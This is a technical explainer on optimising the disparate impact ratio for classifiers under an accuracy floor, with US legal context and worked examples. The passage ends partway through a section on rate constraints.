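# The disparate impact ratio as a training objective under an accuracy constraint

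## The disparate impact ratio and how it is computed

The disparate impact ratio measures how evenly a decision rule spreads a favourable outcome across groups. To compute it, one takes the share of each group that receives that outcome and divides the lowest share by the highest. If a lender approves 30% of the applicants in one group and 60% in another, the ratio is 0.5. Equal approval rates give a ratio of 1. The measure comes from American employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 has long served as a warning sign, and machine learning researchers adopted it to check automated decisions.

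The disparate impact ratio is usually used to test a finished model or as a constraint on training. It can also be the training objective, to be increased while accuracy falls by no more than a set amount. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) sets up a problem of this kind but replaces the ratio with a more tractable quantity. *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* (Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer, 2024) extends a 2023 paper by Strotherm and Hammer and uses both the ratio itself and a substitute.

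### Classifiers, scores and training

A binary classifier takes a description of a case (its features, x) and returns 1 or 0. Here 1 is always the positive decision, the one the person wants, such as a loan or a job interview. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that should be higher when the true answer is more likely to be 1, and then compare it with a threshold. The output is a hard decision, so with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both result in a 1.

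The score depends on the classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, usually written θ. Logistic regression, the standard simple case, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since z = 0 gives a score of 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 splits the space of possible cases along the surface where z = 0, called the decision boundary. Zafar and colleagues describe their classifiers in terms of each person's signed distance from this boundary, with a yes on one side and a no on the other.

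To judge the decisions one needs the true labels, the answers that turned out to be right (or that someone recorded as right). Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the label. The true positive rate is the share of people with label 1 who receive the positive decision, and the false positive rate is the same share among people with label 0. The positive rate, also called the selection rate, ignores the labels: it is the share of all a group's members who receive the positive decision. A simple identity connects these rates. If a fraction π of a group has label 1, then

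positive rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

Two groups can have different positive rates because the classifier makes different errors on them, because their labels differ, or both. The disparate impact ratio does not distinguish between these causes, and much of the argument about it stems from this limitation.

Training means choosing θ, usually by looking for the value that minimizes a loss L(θ) on a set of past cases. The loss grows as the scores get further from the labels. In logistic regression, each person contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Someone with label 1 adds about 0.11 to the loss at a score of 0.9 and about 1.20 at a score of 0.3. Loss and accuracy are related but different. A person with label 1 adds 0.67 to the loss at a score of 0.51 and 0.01 at a score of 0.99, although both scores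 give a correct decision at threshold 0.5.

Constrained training minimises the same loss L(θ) as plain training, but only over values of θ that satisfy a further condition, such as keeping a measure of unfairness below a limit. A tighter limit rules out more values of θ, so the lowest achievable loss either stays the same or rises.

Disparate impact can be addressed before, during or after training. Some methods alter the training data, for instance by flipping the labels of people near the decision boundary so that the disadvantaged group has more positive examples. Others adjust the finished classifier, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. The choice of method matters legally as well as technically.

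### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, such as a race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group, whatever its makers intended. For example, a lifting test for firefighters may exclude far more women than men even though everyone must lift the same weight. In the United States, the theory of disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity.

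Zafar and colleagues define both ideas for classifiers. A classifier shows disparate treatment if its decisions depend on the sensitive attribute (the feature that records group membership), and disparate impact if its outcomes disproportionately hurt or benefit people with a certain value of that attribute. Deleting the attribute from the inputs removes disparate treatment but often leaves disparate impact. Other features, such as a postcode, can carry much of the same information, and a classifier that learns from biased past decisions can reproduce the bias through them.

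Using the attribute at decision time to set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group would be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had refused to promote white firefighters because it feared liability for disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues use group membership only during training, so the finished classifier does not take it as an input and avoids disparate treatment by their own definition. It is less clear whether a court would regard the result as neutral, because training still aims for an outcome defined by group membership.

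The statutes don't specify how much impact is too much. The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, provides a threshold by flagging a selection procedure when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest rate among the groups. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the ratio is 0.40, well below the 0.8 threshold. A panel in California framed the test in the early 1970s, and in 1978 federal agencies put it into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has used in enforcing Title VII. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to ask the employer for a justification, not proof of illegality. The threshold is only a convention, and US courts have questioned it since the 1980s, often preferring tests of statistical significance.

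The rule's legal standing in the United States is now much weaker, at least federally. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to deprioritise the enforcement of disparate-impact claims, and in December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule to remove such liability from its own regulations. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Under that opinion, according to the Justice Department, claimants must show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and must name an equally effective alternative that would reduce them. In July, the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard for schools, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026),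 and the federal personnel office, OPM, struck the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31 according to the employment law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines too, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. Disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII itself, where no agency can remove it, and the EEOC's existing rules stay in force until its rulemaking is complete, as the law firm Seyfarth explains in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). Private and state-law claims also survive the opinion, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment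 in the Digital Age* that these provisions still protect applicants whom AI systems screen.

### The definition for two groups and for many

Write r₀ and r₁ for the positive rates of two groups. Many papers fix in advance which group is the disadvantaged one, say group 0, and define the ratio as r₀/r₁. That works only as long as the assumption holds. If training overshoots and group 0 ends up with the higher rate, r₀/r₁ rises above 1, and a procedure that maximises it would carry on widening the gap in the other direction. The symmetric version avoids this:

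DI = min(r₀/r₁, r₁/r₀).

This form of the ratio lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only when the rates are equal. Zafar and colleagues use it to define the "p%-rule", which a classifier satisfies when the ratio is at least p/100. The four-fifths rule is the case p = 80.

For K groups, Strotherm and colleagues take the minimum of the ratio over all pairs of groups. The smallest of those quotients must have the lowest rate on top and the highest below, so the definition reduces to

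DI = (lowest group positive rate) / (highest group positive rate).

In practice nobody knows the true rates, so one estimates them by counting. If group k has n_k members in the data, and m_k of them receive the positive decision, then r_k = m_k/n_k. Suppose a classifier accepts 12 of 40 people in one group, 30 of 60 in another and 10 of 25 in a third. The rates are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, and DI = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The middle group has no effect on the result, and its rate could move anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50 without changing DI. (These are estimates from a sample, so small groups bring sampling error with them.)

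Another way to extend the ratio from two groups to many is to compare each group with everyone outside it, which is how Zafar and colleagues state the rule in words. For three groups of equal size with rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.33. Comparing each group with all the others pooled gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.40 at worst, because pooling averages the highest rate with the middle one. The worst pooled ratio is never lower than the lowest rate divided by the highest, and it depends on the sizes of the groups. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest is closer to the legal wording, which uses the group with the highest rate as the comparison.

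The same definition covers several attributes at once if each combination of their values counts as a separate group. For example, two sexes and five ethnicities make ten groups, and the ratio depends on the two with the highest and lowest selection rates.

The disparate impact ratio (DI) is based on statistical independence, which means that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the decision they get. When there are only two possible decisions, comparing the groups' positive rates is enough, because each group's rejection rate is 1 minus its positive rate. So if at least one person gets a positive decision, DI = 1 exactly when decision and group are independent in the data. Values below 1 measure how far the classifier is from independence, though there are other ways to measure that distance.

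### Ratio against difference

The main alternative to the ratio is the difference between groups' positive rates. Strotherm and colleagues also define a demographic parity score, which for a binary classifier is the largest such difference between any two groups. Equal rates give a score of 0 and a disparate impact ratio of 1, but when rates are unequal, the two measures can give very different pictures of how large the disparity is.

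A classifier with positive rates of 0.02 and 0.04 for two groups has a ratio of 0.50 and fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. A classifier with rates of 0.48 and 0.50 has a ratio of 0.96 and passes easily. The difference in rates is 0.02 in both cases, so with a thousand applicants in each group, both classifiers accept 20 fewer people from the worse-off group. The ratios differ because members of that group are half as likely to be accepted as members of the other group under the first classifier, and almost equally likely under the second.

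The exact relation between the two measures is

difference = highest rate × (1 − DI).

At a fixed ratio, the permitted gap between groups' rates grows with the highest rate. A DI of 0.8 allows a gap of 0.008 when the highest rate is 0.04, and a gap of 0.10 when it is 0.50. For scarce goods, such as places in a very selective programme, the ratio is stricter than the difference and probably more natural, since a gap of two percentage points sounds negligible but is large relative to the rates. For common outcomes, the ratio can look reassuring even when the gap affects many people.

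One drawback of optimising the ratio is that a classifier can improve it by making more positive decisions for both groups, without narrowing the gap between their rates. For example, the second pair of rates above is the first pair with 0.46 added to both.

### Cases where the definition gives trouble

If a classifier rejects everyone, every positive rate is 0 and DI is 0/0, which is undefined, so software needs a convention for this case. Setting DI to 1 treats the rates as equal, but it lets a procedure that searches for a high ratio get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. Setting DI to 0 prevents this but treats equal rates as maximally unequal. If one group's rate is 0 and the other's is 0.01, DI is 0. It stays 0 as the second rate shrinks, then becomes undefined when that rate reaches 0. The difference between the rates shrinks from 0.01 to 0 without a jump.

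The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Strotherm and colleagues give an example with acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.9. The ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. The corresponding rejection rates are 0.2 and 0.1, which give a ratio of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The group with the lower acceptance rate is nearly as likely to be accepted as the other group, but twice as likely to be rejected. The difference between the groups' rates is 0.1 for both outcomes.

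They answer that disparate impact concerns access to the desired outcome, so only positive decisions should count. This is a reasonable convention, but it requires that one outcome is clearly the desired one and that the data label it 1. In their introductory example, a model outputs 1 when it predicts that a criminal will offend again, so 1 marks the undesired outcome. To apply the ratio in the spirit of the law, one would first have to swap the labels, because otherwise the ratio would compare how often each group is predicted to reoffend.

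The most serious objection is that a classifier that makes no mistakes can fail the four-fifths rule. Such a classifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so by the identity given earlier, each group's positive rate equals π, the share of its members with label 1. If 60% of one group would repay a loan and 30% of another would, the perfect classifier has a DI of 0.5 and fails the rule. Any classifier that passes must then turn down some people who would have repaid or accept some who would not.

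This led Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro to propose a different criterion, equal opportunity, in 2016. It requires equal true positive rates, meaning that people whose true label is 1 should have the same chance of a positive decision in every group. Strotherm and colleagues score it as the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups, so 0 is the best score, and a perfect classifier always achieves it. Equalized odds is a stricter criterion that also requires equal false positive rates.

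Which criterion is better depends mostly on how far one trusts the labels. Zafar and colleagues argue that disparate impact suits cases where the labels are past decisions that were biased against some groups. Where the data show whether each past decision was right, they consider it a potentially misleading notion of fairness. Both arguments seem sound to me, or at least hard to rebut. Suppose the labels record whom earlier managers hired, and those managers passed over good candidates from one group. Those candidates carry label 0, so the true positive rate excludes them, and a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity perfectly while still rejecting them. The disparate impact ratio counts them because it ignores labels, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a gap caused by prejudice from one that reflects a real difference in, say, repayment.

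### Ten people

In this example, a classifier scores ten people, five in each of two groups. A score above the threshold produces a positive decision. The last column uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Person | Group | Score | True label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | A | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | A | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 | A | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| A5 | A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | B | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
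| B2 | B | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| B3 | B | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B4 | B | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| B5 | B | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five people in group A and two of the five in group B receive the positive decision, so the positive rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, well below four-fifths. Nine of the ten decisions match the true label, so the accuracy is 0.9. The one mistake is the decision for A4, who has label 0 but receives the positive decision.

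The same decisions satisfy equal opportunity because the true positive rate is 1 in both groups. All three people in group A with label 1 receive the positive decision, as do both in group B. The false positive rate is 1/2 in group A, because of A4, and 0 in group B. Correcting the decision for A4 would make every decision right and lower group A's positive rate to 3/5. The ratio would rise to 0.67, but the classifier would still fail the four-fifths rule.

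## Making the ratio the objective and accuracy the constraint

In the ten-person example, a classifier that makes no mistakes has a ratio of 0.67, so any higher ratio requires at least one wrong decision. When accuracy and fairness conflict, training can optimize one and put a limit on the other. Fairness-constrained training sets a minimum for the ratio (or a maximum for some measure of unfairness) and looks for the most accurate classifier that meets it. Accuracy-constrained training instead looks for the fairest classifier that meets a minimum accuracy.

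### What each version fixes in advance

An exact solver would find the same trade-off curve either way, meaning the pairs of accuracy and DI at which neither can rise without the other falling. In practice, the choice determines whether the user sets a minimum DI, such as 0.8, before training and learns the accuracy afterwards, or sets a minimum accuracy and learns the DI afterwards.

The accuracy lost to a fairness requirement varies a lot between data sets. In a 2019 extension of their paper, Zafar and colleagues generated two artificial data sets of 4,000 people each, on both of which plain logistic regression has an accuracy of 0.87. In the first, it accepts 33% of one group and 74% of the other. Tightening the fairness constraint until the rates are nearly equal (50% and 51%) lowers the accuracy to 0.74. In the second, group membership is more closely tied to the label, and the rates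 start at 21% and 87%. Bringing them to 47% and 46% lowers the accuracy to 0.60, not far above chance. An organisation that has no use for a classifier with an accuracy below 0.75 would do better to set that as the minimum and maximise the ratio.

The original paper gives a second reason, based on data from a bank's marketing campaign in which the positive class is clients who signed up for a term deposit. The fairness-constrained classifiers evened out the two groups' positive classification rates only by moving people from the group with the higher rate into the negative class, because that reduced accuracy the least. Zafar and colleagues remark that a bank may be more interested in finding subscribers than in losing customers.

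### Minimising covariance under a limit on loss

Their accuracy-constrained version is

minimise |Cov(θ)| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) × L(θ\*).

Here θ\* is the parameter setting that plain training finds, and L(θ\*) is its loss. Cov(θ) is the covariance between group membership and signed distance from the decision boundary, a proxy for the ratio that is much easier to optimise. γ is the fraction of extra loss allowed, so γ = 0.1 permits a loss 10% above the minimum. For the classifiers in the paper, the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find its global optimum.

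They also describe a variant with a separate limit for each person, L_i(θ) ≤ (1 + γ_i) × L_i(θ\*). Setting γ_i = 0 means that the new classifier can't give someone with label 1 a lower score than the plain classifier did, or someone with label 0 a higher one. In their experiments, they required the new classifier to accept everyone in the better-off group whom the plain classifier had accepted. The resulting classifiers accepted more people from both groups, whereas classifiers trained with a single limit on total loss accepted more of the worse-off group and fewer of the better-off one. However, the separate limits gave lower accuracy at the same ratio.

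Zafar and colleagues correctly note that γ = 0 gives maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy, but for their classifiers it leaves the ratio unchanged. The logistic regression loss is strictly convex in the scores. If two classifiers that score the training cases differently both had the lowest loss, a classifier halfway between them would have an even lower one, which is impossible. So γ = 0 allows only the classifier that plain training had already found.

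### The argument from business necessity

Zafar and colleagues present the accuracy-constrained version as the one that fits the business necessity defence. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An employer may use a practice that has a disparate impact if the practice serves a genuine business need.
2. Among the practices that serve this need, the employer has to use the one with the least disparate impact.
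3. For a classifier, training loss or accuracy measures how well it serves the need, so a limit on the loss picks out the acceptable classifiers.
4. The employer therefore has to use the classifier with the least disparate impact within that limit, which is the solution to the optimisation problem.

US courts don't place the duty to find the least discriminatory practice on the employer so directly. Under Title VII, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) summarises the test, the plaintiff shows a disparate impact and the employer answers with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists that serves the same goal and that the employer could find without undue hardship. An employer with a needlessly unequal classifier is therefore safe if no plaintiff can produce a better one. In the 2019 paper, Zafar and colleagues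 write at one point that such a clause "has been argued for", but they state in the introduction that the accuracy-constrained version ensures compliance with it.

In practice, the two readings may differ less than they seem to. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a firm that expects a plaintiff to search for such an algorithm has a reason to search first. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) goes further and credits legal scholars with establishing a duty to search in many contexts.

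Legal sources disagree on whether the law ever requires an employer to give up any accuracy. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) collects wordings of the standard, which range from "equally effective" through "approximately equally effective" to "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". The US housing department, HUD, rejected the "equally effective" test in 2013. Its 2020 rule said that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it returned to its 2013 position and said that some added cost does not rule an alternative out. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) read these statements as implying a middle ground that nobody has defined precisely. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 requires claimants to name an equally effective alternative, so under that view an employer would not have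 to give up any accuracy.

Accuracy is also only a rough measure of business need. A lender usually loses more on a default than on turning away a good customer, so two equally accurate classifiers can differ in profit. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair lending and found firms using several performance measures, including accuracy, the separation between the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters, and forecast losses in dollars.

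Laufer and colleagues show that one can't tell from measured performance whether one classifier is a less discriminatory alternative to another. For example, suppose a rule accepts exactly those people in the firm's old data who have label 1, and everyone who applied after the classifier went into use. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. They propose instead that an alternative counts if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate on future cases and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. They also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory classifier exists at a given level of performance is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But when the firm has full information about the population, an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the least discriminatory classifier.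 It is therefore reasonable to require a firm to get close to that classifier, but not to find it exactly.

Lack of access to demographic data may be the most important practical objection. Many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied keep information on race and sex from model developers because they fear disparate treatment claims. One firm gave its developers an automatic bias estimate but capped the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect recover the demographic information. Optimising the ratio requires computing it for every trial classifier. A cautious compliance department might well refuse to allow this, though whether the law forbids it is a separate and disputed question.

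The legal argument determines the form of the accuracy-constrained version but not the accuracy threshold. Hays and colleagues similarly describe setting an accuracy threshold and then searching for lower disparity as a reflection of the legal framework.

### The ratio itself as the objective

In work first published in 2023, Strotherm and Hammer (2024), in *Fairness-Enhancing Ensemble Classification in Water Distribution Networks*, kept this arrangement but dropped both stand-ins. Their problem is

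minimise −DI(Θ) subject to ACC(Θ) ≥ (1 − λ) × ACC_opt.

Minimising −DI is the same as maximising DI. Θ contains the leak detector's adjustable thresholds and plays the same role as θ. ACC_opt is the best accuracy found when fairness is ignored, and the tolerance λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that accuracy one is willing to give up. The right-hand side of the constraint is the accuracy floor.

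λ limits the number of mistakes directly. With 1,000 people, an ACC_opt of 0.88 and λ = 0.05, accuracy must be at least 0.836, so the classifier may make 164 mistakes instead of 120. γ doesn't set a specific number of extra mistakes, because the loss can rise when scores move towards the threshold without crossing it as well as when they cross. In logistic regression, every mistake at a threshold of 0.5 adds at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the total loss. If the average loss per person is 0.35 and γ = 0.1, the average may rise to 0.385, which guarantees an accuracy of only 1 − 0.385/0.693, or about 0.44. Actual classifiers will normally be far more accurate than the constraint guarantees.

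On the other hand, λ is oddly generous to good classifiers. At an ACC_opt of 0.99, λ = 0.05 lets the error rate rise from 1% to about 6%. At 0.60, the same λ lets it rise only from 40% to 43%. A tolerance on the loss behaves more sensibly in this respect, since it shrinks as the classifier improves. If the loss simply counted mistakes, the two tolerances would correspond through

λ = γ × (1 − ACC_opt)/ACC_opt,

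so with an ACC_opt of 0.9, allowing 45% more mistakes would be the same as setting λ to 0.05.

λ and γ also have different effects when set to zero. Accuracy on n people can take only n + 1 values, so many parameter settings usually share the highest one, and some may have a better ratio than others. The search can choose among these settings when λ = 0, but it has no alternatives when γ = 0.

Experiments with random retraining have found only small gains from choosing among classifiers that are tied or nearly tied in accuracy. Laufer and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on random resamples of the same training data, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and measured it on fresh data. For random forests on the Adult data set (a standard benchmark that asks who earns more than $50,000 a year), the gap was about 0.010 smaller than average and performance was slightly better.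 For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 0.017, but performance also fell. On a smaller credit data set, they found no significant reduction. Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 retrained models, each additional one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Random retraining is a weak way to search, though, and a method that aims at the ratio might find larger gains.

### Every threshold for the ten people

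With ten people and fixed scores, one can solve the problem by checking every threshold. Each interval in the table below includes its lower end.

| Threshold | Positive rate, A | Positive rate, B | DI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.20–0.30 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.30–0.35 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.35–0.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.45–0.55 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
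| 0.55–0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| From 0.90 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |

The best accuracy is 0.9, and thresholds in two intervals reach it. A procedure that ignores fairness could return a threshold of 0.65, where DI is 0.33, as easily as one of 0.5, where DI is 0.5. With λ = 0, the only solution is the threshold of 0.5, which has the same accuracy as 0.65 and a DI about half again as high.

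At λ = 0.12 the accuracy floor is 0.792, so thresholds with an accuracy of 0.8 qualify. The best of them, between 0.35 and 0.45, have a DI of 0.75. At λ = 0.23 the floor is 0.693 and DI reaches 1. Because accuracy moves in steps of 0.1, the result changes only when the floor falls to the next step, so any λ below 0.11 gives the same answer as λ = 0.

At λ = 0.23 there are two very different solutions. A threshold between 0.30 and 0.35 accepts 80% of each group, including all five people with label 1 and three with label 0. A threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 accepts 20% of each group and rejects three of the five people with label 1. Both have a DI of 1 and an accuracy of 0.7, so they are equally good solutions to the optimisation problem, but neither a lender nor the applicants would consider them equally good.

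The floor also applies only to overall accuracy, so it doesn't limit how errors are split between the groups. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to between 0.30 and 0.35 leaves accuracy in group A at 0.8 but lowers it in group B from 1.0 to 0.6. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a less discriminatory alternative must be at least as accurate for each group.

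Part of the accuracy loss in this example comes from using one threshold for everyone. With a threshold of 0.65 for group A and 0.40 for group B, the classifier accepts three people from each group and makes one mistake (B3). DI is 1 and accuracy is still 0.9. But this uses group membership at decision time, which is disparate treatment. A classifier with different weights on the features might reach the same decisions without using group membership, if the features allow it.

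Laufer and colleagues measure performance as the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate, and allow any assignment of decisions to people, including random ones. They show that an equally good rule with equal selection rates exists whenever the original rule's performance is at or below a certain level, which depends on the sizes of the groups and on how far apart their shares of label 1 are. For the ten people, with a weight of 1, that level is 0.8. The classifier with a threshold of 0.5 has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.2, so its performance is exactly 0.8. The result undercuts the claim that any reduction in disparity must lower accuracy. Laufer and colleagues stress, however, that it doesn't guarantee that a usable model can make the required decisions.

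### When accepting everyone becomes a solution

A classifier that accepts everyone always has a DI of 1. Only the accuracy floor keeps this trivial solution out, and a large enough λ lets it in. Let π now stand for the share of people with label 1 in the whole data set. Accepting everyone is right for exactly these people, so its accuracy is π. It meets the floor when π ≥ (1 − λ) × ACC_opt, which rearranges to

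λ ≥ 1 − π/ACC_opt.

For the ten people this gives 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Once λ reaches this value, the trivial solution is allowed, and it ties for best because no classifier can have a DI above 1. At λ = 0.45, for example, the thresholds with an accuracy of 0.7 and a DI of 1 are still available, but the objective ranks them equal to accepting everyone. Breaking ties by accuracy would fix this.

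A weak classifier reaches this limit at a smaller λ. Half the cases in Strotherm and Hammer's data involve a leak, so a detector that always raises the alarm has an accuracy of 0.5. For the smallest leaks, their hand-tuned detector has an accuracy of only 0.62. If ACC_opt were 0.62, a λ of about 0.2 would be enough for the constraint to allow the detector that always raises the alarm. The experiments in *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features* start from a λ that produces perfect fairness and lower it in steps of 0.01, so the trivial solution is at one end of the range they explore.

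### Rare positives

When the fraction π of people with label 1 is small, the accuracy floor rules out accepting everyone but does little to prevent rejecting nearly everyone. A classifier that rejects everyone has a high accuracy, 1 − π. Its ratio is undefined, and software can exclude it, but a classifier that accepts almost nobody has nearly the same accuracy and a well-defined ratio.

In the bank marketing data that Zafar and colleagues used, a classifier can meet the accuracy floor and pass the four-fifths rule without selecting a single subscriber. Of the 41,188 clients, 4,640 subscribed, or 11%. Suppose that the best classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 and that λ is only 0.02, which puts the floor at 0.882. Suppose also that another classifier selects 78 of the 39,210 clients aged 25 to 60 and 4 of the 1,978 others, none of whom subscribed. Its accuracy is 0.885 and its DI is 0.98. A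 perfect classifier would have a DI of only 0.30, because 10% of the clients aged 25 to 60 subscribed, compared with 34% of the others.

A real search would probably not find a classifier this useless, but the problem as stated allows it. The remedy is to constrain something other than plain accuracy. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 0 for both accepting everyone and rejecting everyone, so requiring a minimum above 0 rules out both. Another option is to limit false positives and false negatives separately. According to Laufer and colleagues, Talia Gillis and colleagues did this in 2024 in a method that finds less discriminatory linear classifiers. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that their method also gives a definite answer when no classifier meets the stated criteria.

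### Who sets the tolerance

Strotherm and Hammer leave the choice of λ to the policy maker. Black and colleagues found that in American lending, fair lending teams advise, but business executives usually decide how much performance to give up for a smaller disparity, nearly always case by case. A few firms solved a problem very close to the one above by training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance. Most used a cruder method, removing one input at a time and retraining.

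Many firms tolerated almost no loss in performance. One interviewee said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a performance score as meaningful. Another pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, and asked why a loss of that size should matter only when it would reduce a disparity. This seems a fair challenge, and it suggests a way to choose λ that doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness. A firm could allow at least the decline it already accepts for other reasons.

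Several interviewees wanted regulators to specify a number. That now looks unlikely at the federal level, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its main fair lending regulation. Without such a number, it makes sense to compute the best ratio for a range of tolerances and then choose among them. In the example of the ten people, giving up one step in accuracy raises DI from 0.5 to 0.75, and the decision-maker should know that before choosing λ.

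### When the best known accuracy is not the best

The floor depends on ACC_opt, and for many classifiers nobody knows the true optimum. Strotherm and Hammer take the figure from a training run that maximises accuracy alone. They point out that their objectives are non-convex, so solutions depend heavily on the starting point and may not be global optima. If the accuracy run falls short of the true optimum, the floor is too low. For example, if the true optimum is 0.90 but the run finds 0.86, then with λ = 0.05 the floor is 0.817, and the real sacrifice could be as large as 1 − 0.817/0.90, or about 9%. The accuracy lost to fairness then looks smaller than it is. A fairness run may even be more accurate than the supposed optimum, which would make fairness seem to have improved accuracy.

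The search for a high ratio can get stuck in the same way. For the same ten people, with λ = 0.12, a starting threshold of 0.65 gives a DI of 0.33. Lowering the threshold slightly reduces DI to 0.25. Raising it slightly increases DI to 0.5, but another step up takes accuracy below the floor. A search that only makes small improvements would stop at 0.5 and miss the DI of 0.75 at a threshold of 0.40.

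Strotherm, Ashraf and Hammer ran into this problem on a larger water network, where the detector has 33 thresholds to set instead of 3. Starting the fairness run from the hand-tuned thresholds gave poor results, so they started it from the accuracy run's solution. That solution meets the floor for every λ, so a search that keeps the best acceptable point it has found can't finish with a lower ratio on the training data than it started with.

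## Why the exact ratio cannot be optimised by gradient descent

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent, not by checking every threshold. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the function changes as that parameter moves. Gradient descent repeats a single step:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient.

The step size η is a small positive number. In logistic regression, a change in a weight shifts people's scores and therefore the loss, so the gradient gives a direction. On −DI, the same procedure never leaves its starting point:

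1. DI depends on the parameters only through hard decisions.
2. In a finite data set, a hard decision changes only when a change in the parameters carries some person's score across the threshold.
3. DI is therefore constant between these crossings and can jump at them. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps.
4. A gradient of zero leaves θ where it was, so the method gets no direction.

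"Almost everywhere" means that the exceptions take up no length, area or volume in the space of parameters.

### The ratio written with indicators

The indicator I(statement) equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If person i has the score s_i(θ) and the threshold is t, the positive rate of group k is

r_k(θ) = (1/n_k) × Σ I(s_i(θ) > t),

where the sum runs over the n_k members of the group. Then

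DI(θ) = min r_k(θ) / max r_k(θ),

with the minimum and maximum taken over the groups. The parameters appear only inside the indicators.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, write positive rates in the same way and study limits on weighted sums of them, which they call rate constraints. The four-fifths rule fits this form. For two groups a and b, requiring r_a ≥ 0.8 × r_b is the same as requiring

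0.8 × (positive rate of b) + (rejection rate of a) ≤ 1.

This version has no division in it, but the indicators are still there.

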